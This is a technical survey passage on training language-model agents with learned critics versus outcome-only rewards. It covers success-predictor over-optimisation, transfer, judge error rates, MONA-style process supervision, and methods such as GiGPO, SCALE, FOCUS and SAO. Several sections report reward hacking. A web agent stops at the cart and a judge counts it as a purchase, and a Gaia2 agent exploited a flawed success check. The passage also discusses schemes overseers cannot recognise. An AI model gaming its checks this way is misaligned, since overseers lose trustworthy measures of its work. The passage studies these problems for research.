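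He names two possible causes: the policy may move too far from the critic's training data, or the data may contain too few attempts. He says he controlled for the first and studied the second by comparing 10,000 attempts with 70,000. But the causes are hard to separate. In the example above, B does harm only because both the critic has little data on it and the policy moves towards it.

Another run with 10,000 attempts was also unstable, with success falling from 64% to 32% before it recovered. With the mixed labels described earlier, which drew on 70,000 attempts by a reference policy, success rose steadily to 82%. The reference policy succeeded only 65% of the time, so its data was useful even though the trained agent ended up much better.

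Choudhury also tried to detect over-optimisation by training an ensemble of critics on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose during training. If their errors had been independent, an action that one critic overrated would usually have got lower scores from the others. The critics probably shared errors because all the data came from the same policy, so every critic lacked evidence about the same rare actions.

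Retraining the critic works better because the new data contains the actions that the policy now takes more often. After training with β = 0.05, B appears in 17% of attempts instead of 1%, so the next critic can learn its true value. Choudhury's policy improved again after each retraining. Keeping each new policy close to the previous one limits the damage between retrainings.

Neither remedy shows when to stop training. Choudhury regards detecting over-optimisation without measuring real success as an open problem, so the developer has to run the agent periodically and keep the best version. With 400 attempts per check and a success rate near 80%, a fall of about six percentage points between two checks equals two standard errors. PPO and SCALE collect fresh attempts for every update, so the developer can measure success without extra runs. AgentPRM trains its policy without running the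 environment, so the developer has to run separate checks.

*Are Value Functions Generalizable?*, a researcher's blog post about training web agents, recommends training the critic on each new batch before computing the policy's advantages, so that the policy never learns from an out-of-date critic. The post's critic uses squared error, but the same reasoning applies to cross-entropy. However, the critic may memorise the batch. It would then predict 1 at every step of a successful attempt and 0 at every step of a failed one, so the changes in predicted success would all be zero. Developers who follow this advice should therefore limit the number of critic updates per batch.

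### New tasks, sites and agents

Two studies of transfer compare attempts at the same task, so a critic cannot do well just by recognising easy tasks.

In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter critic on WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, using value labels from a tree search and a squared-error loss. They then tested the critic on six other environments. For each task, an agent made five attempts and the critic chose one. For comparison, they also asked an 8-billion-parameter language model without this training to choose.

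| Unseen environment | One greedy attempt | Untrained judge, best of five | Critic, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 52.1 | 58.3 | 70.6 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 22.5 | 20.3 | 30.0 |
| PDDL (planning games) | 37.7 | 22.9 | 33.3 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| ToolQuery (looking up facts) | 76.1 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| ToolOperation (to-do lists and sheets) | 41.6 | 41.9 | 43.9 |

The critic raised the average score across all nine environments, weighted by test-set size, by 8.8 points over one greedy attempt. Three of the nine were used for training, but the gain was just as large on the six unseen ones, with an unweighted average of 9.7 points.

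The untrained judge is a better baseline because it also chooses from five attempts. On BabyAI, which resembles two of the training environments, the critic beat the judge by 12.3 points. It scored 1.0 point lower than the judge on one tool-use environment and 2.0 points higher on the other. The critic therefore seems to have transferred much better to similar household and grid worlds than to tool use. The critic may not have caused the drop on PDDL, since the judge did even worse there. The five sampled attempts may have been worse than the greedy one.

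These results are for finished attempts. When the critic instead chose among partial attempts in a beam search, the average gain on the six unseen environments was slightly smaller, at 8.6 points. Xia and colleagues did not train a policy with the critic, so their experiments do not test whether its scores would stay reliable if a policy were trained to maximise them.

The critic also helped agents whose attempts were not in its training data. It raised the average score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama agent by 12.6 points and that of a 1-billion-parameter agent by 2.9. Choosing among five attempts can help only if at least one is good, which partly explains why the stronger agent gained more. A Qwen agent gained 7.2 points on average, but its score on ToolQuery fell from 80.0 to 48.3. An average can hide a failure this large, so developers should test each combination of agent and environment.

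Transfer to new websites remains untested here. WebShop is the only web environment in the study, and the critic trained on it.

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, give their critic a few labelled attempts at the new task instead of expecting it to work with none. Their model, Precog-RM, makes a prediction as follows:

1. A fixed text encoder converts every action and every response from the environment into a vector.
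2. A small transformer turns the vectors from one attempt into a single vector.
3. The program averages the vectors of the labelled successes and, separately, those of the labelled failures.
4. The predicted probability of success is σ(d_F − d_S), where d_F and d_S are the new attempt's distances to the failure and success averages.

For example, an attempt at distance 2 from the successes and 3 from the failures gets σ(1) = 0.73. Training minimizes binary cross-entropy on the outcome and updates only the small transformer and its input layer.

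Each training example contains equal numbers of successes and failures, so the model's output is the probability of success assuming that half of all attempts succeed. On a task with a 20% success rate, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a success probability of only 0.5 after the developer corrects the odds for this balancing.

Gill and colleagues collected 50 attempts per task from each of three language models on τ²-bench, BFCL-v3 and AgentClinic, which simulates medical consultations. They kept only tasks with both successes and failures and held out a third of the tasks for testing. They computed AUROC within each task.

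Given four successes and four failures as examples, Precog-RM reached an AUROC on new tasks of 0.918 on τ²-bench, 0.876 on BFCL-v3 and 0.784 on AgentClinic. With one of each, it reached 0.871, 0.840 and 0.713. These results are strong compared with the within-task figures of about 0.6 that Hathidara's agents reached on ALFWorld. But Precog-RM had labelled examples and, in this test, read the complete attempt, including any mistake such as a forbidden flight change.

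The model also does not use the order of steps, and adding position information made it perform worse. It can learn that an attempt containing a certain call resembles failed attempts, but the study does not test whether it can choose between two actions that follow the same prefix.

Gill and colleagues used a version trained on partial attempts to measure how early the outcome becomes predictable. They stopped an attempt once its score rose above 0.9 or fell below 0.1. On τ²-bench, this stopped 45% of attempts early and saved 20% of all steps. The predictions were correct for 84% of the stopped attempts. On AgentClinic, predictions from partial attempts were close to chance, partly because success there depends on luck. When they repeatedly resampled the final diagnosis after the same consultation, the three models often gave both right and wrong answers.

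Transfer between agents worked fairly well. Average AUROC was 0.795 when the training attempts came from one other language model, 0.835 when they came from two others, and about 0.86 when they included attempts by the tested model. Transfer between benchmarks failed. On τ²-bench, a model trained only on the other two benchmarks scored 0.816, slightly below the 0.829 scored by the same network with random weights. The random network did well because it also received the labelled examples. The lack of benefit from training on other benchmarks fits AgentRM's small gains over an untrained judge in tool use.

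Gill and colleagues also used the predictions as rewards when training an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO on τ²-bench's retail tasks. If the model was confident, the program stopped the attempt and used the predicted outcome in place of the real one. The agent started at 20.8% success, and ordinary GRPO raised this to 35.0%. The results over three training runs were:

- With a threshold of 0.8, and 4 of every 16 attempts always running to the end, success was 35.6% and training took 10.1% less computation.
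- With the same threshold, no compulsory full attempts and starting examples from a different language model, success was 31.9% and the saving was 47.3%.
- Lowering that second setting's threshold to 0.7 gave 28.3% success and a 63.0% saving.

Gill and colleagues say the 47.3% saving keeps performance comparable, since the score is within one standard deviation of GRPO's. However, the difference of 3.1 points has a standard error of about 3.0, so a loss of nine points is also consistent with the data. The compulsory full attempts seem worth running, because they supply real rewards and fresh examples as the policy changes.

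### Mistakes in the success check

Even with fresh data from the right tasks, a critic predicts whether the check will accept an attempt. Suppose the check wrongly accepts a failure with probability ρ⁺ and wrongly rejects a success with probability ρ⁻. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the expected reward for each true outcome. Averaging it over outcomes with true success probability μ gives the value that the critic learns:

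μ_check = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)μ

If the success check's errors depend only on whether the attempt really succeeded, and its two error rates, ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, add up to less than 1, the check preserves the order of actions. It still shrinks the differences between their values.

Automatic judges of web agents have large error rates. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 language-model judges with expert labels for 1,302 attempts on five web benchmarks. At most 70% of the attempts that each judge accepted were real successes. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks were more precise, at 83.8%, but accepted only 55.9% of the real successes. One rule rejected a correct answer because it gave the national park's name in a full sentence instead of alone.

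Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested two earlier judges and their own Universal Verifier in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. Their verifier writes a list of criteria for the task, finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and then scores the attempt. The first two columns below give error rates against human labels on 140 attempts. The last column applies the formula to two actions whose true success probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, a difference of 0.30.

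| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Difference the critic learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 45% | 24% | 0.09 |
| WebVoyager's judge with a newer model | 10% | 44% | 0.14 |
| WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 0.14 |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 0.20 |

Detecting a difference of 0.09 takes roughly ten times as many attempts as detecting one of 0.30. Replacing the model behind WebVoyager's judge mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

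Human labels are also uncertain. The Universal Verifier agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Rosset and colleagues also re-examined 30 attempts that the experts in Lù and colleagues' study had marked as successes. They counted 8 of them as failures under their own guidelines.

Checks that inspect the state of the software are usually better. In *OpenComputer* (2026), hard-coded checks agreed with people on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while a language-model judge agreed with them on 95. However, hard-coded checks can reject good attempts if the environment has faults. *Agent World Model* (2026) trained tool-use agents with both kinds of check. Agents trained with a language-model judge alone did worst, and those whose judge also received the database changes did best. Even with that information, judges changed their verdict on 9–24% of attempts over five repeats,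 depending on the model.

A final check before accepting an agent's work does not remove the problem either. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), such a check rejected 61% of invalid attempts at retail tasks and 17% of correct ones. Of the 130 attempts it accepted, 54 were invalid.

The errors do the most damage when they depend on something the agent can control. In one example from Lù and colleagues, a user asks the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent puts the right box in the cart, stops and reports that it has found the product, and the judge counts this as a purchase.

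Suppose that checking out succeeds half the time, and that the judge accepts 60% of attempts that stop at the cart. If the policy chooses each option half the time and the judge makes no other mistakes, the values are:

| Action at the cart | True Q | True advantage | Learned Q | Learned advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check out | 0.50 | +0.25 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Stop and report | 0 | −0.25 | 0.60 | +0.05 |

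The true value of the prefix with the cereal in the cart is 0.25, but the critic learns 0.55. Training now favours stopping. As the policy stops more often, the learned value rises towards 0.60 and the true value falls towards zero.

The mistake also affects the steps before the cart. With λ = 1, every step of a wrongly accepted attempt gets credit of 1 − p, which is positive even for steps that contributed nothing. With a smaller λ, the inflated value of 0.55 raises the credit for any step that leads to the cart. A more accurate critic makes this worse, because it identifies more precisely which steps make a wrong acceptance likely. Testing the critic's calibration against the same judge would not reveal the mistake, because the critic predicts that judge's verdicts correctly.

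Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from errors in a success check depends more on whether the policy can find and repeat an error than on how common the error is. In one study they cite, flipping the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions lowered final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, an error that the policy could trigger lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics and code, but agents can exploit flawed checks too. An agent trained with reinforcement learning for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of agents in changing environments, learned to exploit a weakness in the success check, and the developers later fixed the weakness.

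If the errors are random and their rates are known, the developer can recover the true probability as (μ_check − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻). This correction would not work in the cereal example, because the judge's error depends on what the agent did. In that case, the developer has to change the check, for instance by looking for a completed order in the shop's database.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a system that, for tasks code cannot check, accepts an attempt only if several judge calls agree that it succeeded. If three independent calls each accepted 20% of failures, all three would accept the same failure 0.8% of the time. But real judges share many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes. Requiring agreement also rejects more real successes.

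The success check needs retesting as the agent improves. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers became stronger. Regular human review of accepted attempts, especially new kinds of success, would reveal such a decline.

### Step scores and oversight of the process

A critic trained on outcomes learns only what leads to a passing result, even though scoring individual steps resembles supervising how the agent works. The research organisation Ought (2022) argued for supervising the process instead, by training systems to take actions that look good to a human in advance. It argued that this works for long tasks whose outcomes are not available, and that it leaves no outcome measure for the system to game.

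The help desk example shows the difference, because its success check doesn't test whether the customer has confirmed a booking. Suppose 95% of attempts pass when the agent books at once and 85% pass when it waits for confirmation, because some customers then change their request. If the policy does each half the time, a perfect critic gives booking at once a credit of +0.05 and waiting a credit of −0.05. A supervisor who knows the rules would score waiting higher.

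Experiments on reasoning also show that correct answers don't guarantee correct steps. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, outcome feedback led to final-answer error rates similar to those from process feedback and needed less labelling, but getting the reasoning steps right required process feedback. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* that training only on outcomes can improve accuracy while making the reasoning less complete or consistent.

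The stronger argument for process supervision concerns what the reward measures, rather than ease of learning. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than from step-level feedback.

Farquhar and colleagues develop this argument in *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In their method, the reward for an action is the sum of any immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training maximises this sum for each action separately, so an action gets no credit for later rewards. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer can recognise as useful. It gains nothing from the first step of a scheme the overseer does not understand, even if the scheme would later earn a high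 reward.

Replacing MONA's overseer with a critic fitted to outcomes would bring back the incentive that MONA removes. One-step credit from such a critic also scores each action by a forecast of future success, but the critic learns its forecast from later rewards, so if an opaque scheme passes the success check, the scheme's first step gets a high score.

Under MONA, an action can still mislead the overseer, although Farquhar and colleagues consider such single-step failures easier to address. MONA also does not reward good actions whose value the overseer does not recognise, which could limit the agent on tasks where people's foresight is poor. *Thoughts on process based supervision* therefore presents the approach as a modest way to avoid accidentally rewarding dangerous behaviour rather than a complete solution.

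Step scores may still help people supervise agents, even if they are a poor substitute for that supervision. A reviewer with a 64-step record can start where predicted success changes sharply. Rosset and colleagues provide some evidence that automatic analysis helps. Annotators first judged web attempts without help, then saw the Universal Verifier's scores and reasons. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly always from success to failure after its output showed them something they had missed. However, some may have deferred to the verifier, and its written reasons, which are tied to screenshots, are more informative than a bare probability.

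A critic trained on task success also fails to flag errors that the success check misses. Its score rises slightly when the agent books without confirmation or stops at the cart, so a reviewer who looks only for drops in the score would miss both errors. Reviewers should also look at unexpected rises and read a random sample of attempts in full.

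## Comparison with outcome-only reward in tool use, search and coding

Training on the final outcome alone gives every step of an attempt the same noisy credit. A critic can reduce that noise, but it can also introduce errors that do not average out over more attempts.

### Signal dilution

In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) worked out when uniform credit is most harmful. They call a step routine if every action the policy might take there leads to the same distribution of final rewards. With a 0/1 reward, this means the same probability of success. All other steps are critical. For example, once a coding agent has decided to look at the failing tests, it hardly matters whether it runs the whole suite, runs one test or opens a saved log, but the choice of which file to patch matters a lot. The decision density ρ is the average number of critical steps in an attempt divided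 by the total number of steps.

At a routine step, the attempt's GRPO score does not depend on the action, so the updates from that step average to zero over many attempts. In any single attempt, though, the score is rarely zero, so the update moves the policy in a random direction. Pernot and Retault call this signal dilution.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect is. Suppose C of an attempt's T steps are critical and every step with nonzero credit adds about the same variance. The useful part of the update comes from the C critical steps under either method. With GRPO, the variance is proportional to T. With a perfect critic, every routine step has an advantage of exactly zero, so the variance is proportional to C. The ratio of the two signal-to-noise ratios is then

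√(T/C) = 1/√ρ

If two of the twelve steps in the flight-change example are critical, ρ is 1/6 and the critic's signal-to-noise ratio is about 2.4 times GRPO's. GRPO would need about six times as many attempts to match it, because averaging over n times as many attempts raises the ratio by a factor of √n. A long task does not necessarily favour a critic. If all 64 steps of a software task were critical, the formula would give the critic no advantage that grows with length.

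The formal result gives the rate at which the ratio grows, up to constant factors. It assumes that the critical part of the task stays the same as routine steps are added, that the policy still varies its actions at routine steps, and that attempts at the same task do not all end the same way. Late in training, a policy may always take the same action at a routine step, which then adds little noise. Pernot and Retault therefore treat 1/√ρ as an upper limit on how fast the advantage can grow.

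An imperfect critic lowers this limit. If its errors add noise of variance σ² per step, the ratio grows as

1/√(ρ + σ²)

Ignoring constants, the formula gives 7.1 for ρ = 0.02 with a perfect critic, 5.0 with σ² = 0.02 and 2.1 with σ² = 0.2. So the tasks where a critic could help most are also those where its errors do the most damage. The formula covers only errors that leave the average update unchanged. It does not cover the errors of Choudhury's critics, whose scores all rose together while real success fell.

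Pernot and Retault tested the theory in a small artificial environment, where the agent must choose the right door at each critical step and can take any path at the routine steps in between. As they varied ρ from 1 to 1/51, the measured signal-to-noise advantage grew from 2.3 to 17.4, with an exponent of −0.508 against a predicted −0.5. The effect on learning was much smaller. At ρ = 1, both methods needed about the same number of training steps to reach an average reward of 0.9. At ρ = 1/51, trajectory-level credit needed 2.1 times as many, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 2.5. These step counts exclude the extra continuations that the critic ran to estimate values in the learning test.

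No one has measured ρ for real language-model agents, as Pernot and Retault acknowledge. A developer could estimate it with the ranking test described earlier by sampling different actions from the same prefix and checking how often the choice of action changes the success rate.

The theory also depends on how training uses the critic. With λ = 1, even with a perfect critic, a routine step at a prefix with a value of 0.5 gets an advantage of +0.5 if the attempt succeeds and −0.5 if it fails. The critic reduces noise as a baseline but does not remove the dilution. Removing the dilution requires a lower λ, which makes training rely on the critic's later predictions.

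### GiGPO: credit for steps without a critic

A method can also give each step its own credit without training a critic. Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), which Feng, Xue and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by comparing attempts that reach the same state. It works as follows:

1. The agent makes a group of attempts at one task, and each attempt gets its usual GRPO score.
2. The program finds environment states that occur more than once in the group, called anchor states.
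3. At each anchor state, it compares the discounted rewards that followed the different actions and normalises them as GRPO does for whole attempts.
4. It adds the resulting step score to the attempt's score.

Suppose the agent tries to heat a mug eight times, and in five of those attempts it stands at the same counter with the mug in hand. From there it goes to the microwave three times, succeeding twice, and to the fridge twice, failing both times. Ignoring the discount, the average reward across these five attempts is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The step score is therefore +1.22 after a success and −0.82 after a failure, which averages to +0.54 for going to the microwave and −0.82 for going to the fridge.

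This comparison uses real outcomes instead of a critic's estimates, which can overrate an action. But like Choudhury's averaged labels, it needs several attempts to reach the same state, so it can't score actions in states that only one attempt reached. Two attempts can also reach the same visible state after different earlier actions. If the agent washed the mug in only one of them, the step score partly reflects the washing.

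GiGPO is therefore a better baseline than GRPO for testing a critic. If a critic-based method beats GRPO but only matches GiGPO, the gain may come from step-level credit, which a developer can get without the critic.

### SCALE on five benchmarks

Liu and colleagues compared SCALE with both methods. Of the methods compared, only SCALE is known to use a success predictor trained with binary cross-entropy. It also has a return head trained with squared error. The figures below are success rates for the first three benchmarks and average scores over four attempts per task for the other two.

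| Benchmark | Model | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO | Strongest rival | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.4 | 72.8 | 86.1 | 91.4 (BEACON) | 93.4 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 80.4 | 77.6 | 90.8 | 94.5 (BEACON, CAPO) | 97.4 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.9 | 21.1 | 25.8 | 45.3 (BEACON) | 46.8 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 24.0 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 64.3 (BEACON) | 66.5 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 | 56.8 | 65.0 | 76.6 (CAPO) | 78.1 |
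| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7 | 66.1 | 72.8 | 79.7 (BEACON) | 83.8 |
| BFCL-v4 | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.75 | 37.50 | 43.75 | 43.75 (GiGPO) | 44.25 |
| BFCL-v4 | Qwen3-8B | 36.25 | 37.75 | 47.25 | 47.25 (GiGPO) | 51.75 |
| AppWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.36 | 30.70 | 35.44 | 40.74 (SeeUPO) | 42.89 |
| AppWorld | Qwen3-8B | 26.68 | 31.71 | 40.09 | 50.39 (SeeUPO) | 49.12 |

PPO has a critic but scored below GRPO in eight of the ten rows, so a critic alone was no advantage. SCALE and GiGPO both beat GRPO in every row. SCALE's gain was between 7 and 26 points, and GiGPO's was between 18% and 93% of SCALE's, with the lowest share on ScienceWorld and the highest on BFCL-v4 with the older model.

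Most of the strongest competing methods also have no critic. BEACON gives credit for reaching milestones in a task, and SeeUPO optimises whole sequences without a value model. Of the competing methods in the table, only CAPO trains a critic. SCALE's margin over the best competing method ranges from −1.3 to +4.5 points, much smaller than its margin over GRPO.

Some of these margins are too small to mean much. On BFCL-v4 with Qwen2.5-7B, SCALE leads GiGPO by 0.5 points, which is two attempts out of 400 if the test has 100 tasks, as the scores suggest. Its lead is larger on the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts, at 55% compared with 49%.

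AppWorld's average score includes partial credit, so it is not a success rate. With Qwen3-8B, SeeUPO has the higher average, but SCALE fully solved more tasks at least once in four attempts (68.4% compared with 65.8%). With Qwen2.5-7B, SCALE has the higher average, but SeeUPO fully solved more tasks at least once. The percentages fit a test of 114 tasks, so SCALE's lead in solved tasks with Qwen3-8B is three tasks, and SeeUPO's lead with Qwen2.5-7B is one.

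ScienceWorld's success rates count any attempt that ends with a score above zero, and reaching the step limit can count as ending. Liu and colleagues call this a loose measure and apply it to every method. SCALE's success head learned to predict the same outcome, so on ScienceWorld it estimates the probability of ending with a score above zero, not of completing the whole task.

At least some of the baselines also look copied rather than rerun, so small differences in the setup could account for part of SCALE's lead. Liu and colleagues say that all trained methods had the same starting model, number of attempts and evaluation. But GRPO's scores with the 7-billion-parameter model, 66.1% on WebShop and 77.6% on ALFWorld, match those in the T2SPO paper, which took the WebShop figure from earlier work. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* reports the same GRPO scores for the smaller model, 56.8% and 72.8%.

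### FOCUS

A developer can also combine a critic with real continuations. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) uses continuations to check the critic where it is most likely to be wrong. It trains the critic with squared error and uses it to score an agent's position only at certain points in an attempt.

When a long attempt fills the model's context window, the agent compacts the record: it writes notes on what it has found, discards the full record and continues from the notes. FOCUS treats the stretch between two compactions as one segment. A segment may contain more than a dozen steps, and all the tokens the agent writes in it get the same credit.

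After the first attempts at a task, a program decides where to start the next continuation. Suppose the critic predicted v at some point and one attempt from there has ended with outcome z, either 0 or 1. If d is the distance between v and z, the estimated benefit of another continuation is

d(1 + d)/24

For a failed attempt, this value is 0.071 if the critic predicted 0.9 and 0.005 if it predicted 0.1, so the program is much more likely to choose the first point. The general formula also accounts for how many attempts have already continued from a point. Points created by new continuations become candidates too, so the search can go deeper.

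The program then blends the critic's prediction with the evidence. With n branches from a point, the refined value is

(v + nG)/(1 + n)

where G is the average of the refined values at the ends of the branches, or of the real outcomes if the branches ended the task. The critic's prediction therefore counts as much as one branch. If it predicted 0.9 and the only branch failed, the refined value is 0.45. If a second branch succeeds, the value rises to (0.9 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.63.

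Each direct branch counts once, no matter how many continuations the program later runs below it. This avoids the bias of averaging over a selective search. The credit for a segment is the refined value at its end minus the refined value at its start, which is one-step credit with λ = 0. The critic trains on G.

Jiang and colleagues tested FOCUS on BrowseComp-Plus, DeonticBench and LocBench. In DeonticBench, the agent applies tax law and airline baggage rules to described cases. In LocBench, it receives a real bug report or feature request from GitHub and must identify which files need changing. They compared FOCUS with GRPO and with VinePPO, which estimates intermediate values from continuations without training a critic. All three methods had a matched budget for generating text in each training step.

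| Test | Model | GRPO | VinePPO | FOCUS | FOCUS minus GRPO (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2 | 46.6 | 55.4 | +7.2 (2.41 to 12.05) |
| DeonticBench | Qwen3.5-9B | 52.4 | 49.4 | 56.5 | +4.1 (0.59 to 7.69) |
| LocBench, top file | Qwen3.5-9B | 70.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 | +2.3 (−1.15 to 8.05) |
| LocBench, top five files | Qwen3.5-9B | 80.5 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 0.0 (−2.30 to 2.30) |
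| DeonticBench | Qwen3.5-27B | 74.3 | 74.9 | 76.3 | +2.0 (−1.18 to 5.33) |

Chance in the choice of test tasks would not easily explain the gains on BrowseComp-Plus and on DeonticBench with the smaller model. The other three intervals include zero. The intervals come from resampling the test results, so they do not include variation between training runs. On the DeonticBench tasks marked as hard, GRPO scored slightly higher with the smaller model (28.2% compared with 26.8%), and the two methods tied at 43.7% with the larger one.

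The BrowseComp-Plus result is the most convincing, because Jiang and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint on 83 validation tasks and then tested it on 249 others. The LocBench scores for FOCUS are its best from any evaluation during training, and reporting the best score tends to overstate performance.

An ablation of FOCUS on DeonticBench helps explain the gain. Choosing continuation points at random, with the critic, segment credit and everything else unchanged, lowered the score from 56.5% to 52.7%, almost the same as GRPO's 52.4%. The critic therefore improved results on this benchmark mainly by helping to choose where to add continuations. A rival rule that favors points likely to produce both successes and failures reached 55.9%. Given the same predictions, this rule and FOCUS rank points in the same order for the first extra continuation. On BrowseComp-Plus, training was slower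 without the extra continuations, especially early on.

VinePPO's poor results are weak evidence against replacing a critic with continuations, because it estimated the value at each compaction point from only one continuation. Such an estimate is either 0 or 1, so if the true probability of success is 0.5, it is always wrong by 0.5.

Late in training, agents trained with GRPO made far fewer tool calls on all three benchmarks, often submitting an answer straight after a compaction. In one tax case, the agent read a rule that sets a deduction to zero if either spouse itemises deductions, ignored the condition and submitted after a single tool call, having used two of its 48 turns. Jiang and colleagues suspect that early submission is easy to reinforce when every action gets the same credit, because a lucky guess then also reinforces the decision to stop. Agents trained with FOCUS and VinePPO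 kept their tool use near its initial level, so the difference may come from assigning credit by segment rather than from the critic.

### SAO and GLM-5.2

A critic can also be useful when training is asynchronous. Coding tasks vary greatly in length, so a training system that waits for every attempt leaves many processors idle. Asynchronous training avoids this by updating the policy while other attempts are still running. GRPO is poorly suited to this because it cannot score any attempt until the whole group is finished, and by then the policy may have changed several times since the first attempt ended.

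*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, a method that makes one attempt per task and gets the baseline from a critic. Each attempt can enter training as soon as it finishes. SAO was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token. This shows that a critic is practical at that scale, but Hou and colleagues report no comparison with outcome-only training on GLM-5.2 itself.

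SAO's critic predicts a value at every token the agent writes. The credit calculation skips tool outputs, linking the last token of one action to the first token of the next. Hou and colleagues pretrain the critic on a large dataset. During reinforcement learning, they freeze its attention layers and update the critic twice for every policy update. They give a squared-error critic loss when introducing standard PPO but do not state a separate one for SAO.

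The method also changes how training handles out-of-date attempts. If a token's probability has moved outside a set range since the agent wrote it, the token contributes nothing to the policy update. This rule, called direct double-sided importance sampling (DIS), also works with GRPO, so the fairest baseline is GRPO with DIS.

On SWE-Bench Verified, where an agent fixes real GitHub issues and tests check the result, Qwen3-30B-A3B initially solved 23.0% of issues. GRPO with DIS raised this to 27.0%, and SAO raised it to 29.8%. The benchmark has 500 issues, so the gap between the two methods is 14 issues. If each method attempted every issue once and the results were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.8 points, as large as the gap.

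The differences on mathematics problems with a Python tool were larger. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 |
| GRPO with DIS | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| SAO with a running average instead of a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 training steps, and its figures are from before the collapse. DIS accounts for 9.3 points of SAO's 13.1-point lead over standard GRPO on AIME, and for 16 of the 20 points on BeyondAIME. Most of the gain therefore comes from the handling of old data rather than from the critic, and a comparison with standard GRPO alone would not have separated the two.

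Even in the comparison with DIS, the batches differed as well as the critic. Each GRPO batch had eight attempts at each of 16 problems, while each SAO batch had one attempt at each of 128 problems. SAO therefore trained on eight times as many problems per batch, and this variety may have helped it.

#### Values for tokens or for steps

Hou and colleagues also tried step-level values, with one advantage for all the tokens in a step. In one version, the value of a step was the average of the critic's predictions at its tokens. In the other, it was the prediction at the last token, the only one on which the critic trained. After 400 training steps, the results were:

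| Critic | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level | 89.8 | 66.8 |
| Step-level, last token | 87.3 | 62.8 |
| Step-level, average | 85.8 | 60.5 |

They attribute the difference to the finer training signal that token-level values give both models. The difference is direct evidence against step-level values, but it comes from mathematics with Python, not from the coding benchmark. A step in that setting can contain thousands of tokens of reasoning, with several good and bad ideas that would all get the same credit. An action that clicks a button or calls a booking tool contains much less that would need separate credit.

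The last-token version also makes its prediction before the tool responds, so it estimates Q rather than V. Like Xi and colleagues' progress term, its step credit therefore wrongly credits an action with the environment's response to the previous one. A step-level critic that predicts just before each action, as SCALE's does, avoids this problem, so the experiment does not rule out step-level critics in general.

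### Li²SAO and the cold critic

SAO depends on a pretrained critic that its developers have not released. In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of DigiRL, tested a version of SAO without that critic. Their version, LiSAO, uses a token-level critic that starts from the policy's weights and is trained with squared error. They compared LiSAO with GRPO on Qwen3-4B models, training on mathematics problems both with and without a Python interpreter.

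At first, the critic did much worse than a constant prediction would have. When policy updates began, after ten steps of critic training, its explained variance was about −3 without tools and −5 with Python. It reached zero only around step 30 without tools and step 36 with Python.

The policy lagged for longer. On three years of AIME problems, LiSAO was 9.9 points behind GRPO at step 100 without tools and 6.0 points behind with Python. By step 500, it was 1.7 points behind without tools and 1.4 points ahead with Python. This fits the idea that crediting steps separately matters more when an attempt contains several tool calls, although both final gaps are small for a test of 90 problems.

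Li²SAO starts with groups of attempts at each problem and later switches to single attempts. In the first phase, the agent makes eight attempts per problem, and the policy trains on GRPO scores. The critic trains on each attempt's reward minus its group's average, using only groups with both successes and failures. Unlike the critic in the earlier two-task example, it therefore cannot lower its loss just by predicting how hard each problem is.

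The critic's loss skips the text that attempts share before they diverge, since nothing in that text can show which attempt will succeed. A ranking term also penalises the critic unless it scores the end of a failed attempt far enough below the end of a successful one. The program switches to single attempts when the critic meets two conditions for ten steps in a row: its explained variance within groups exceeds 0.2, and it orders more than 65% of the success–failure pairs correctly. Both figures are smoothed over time, and the switch always happens between step 60 and step 150.

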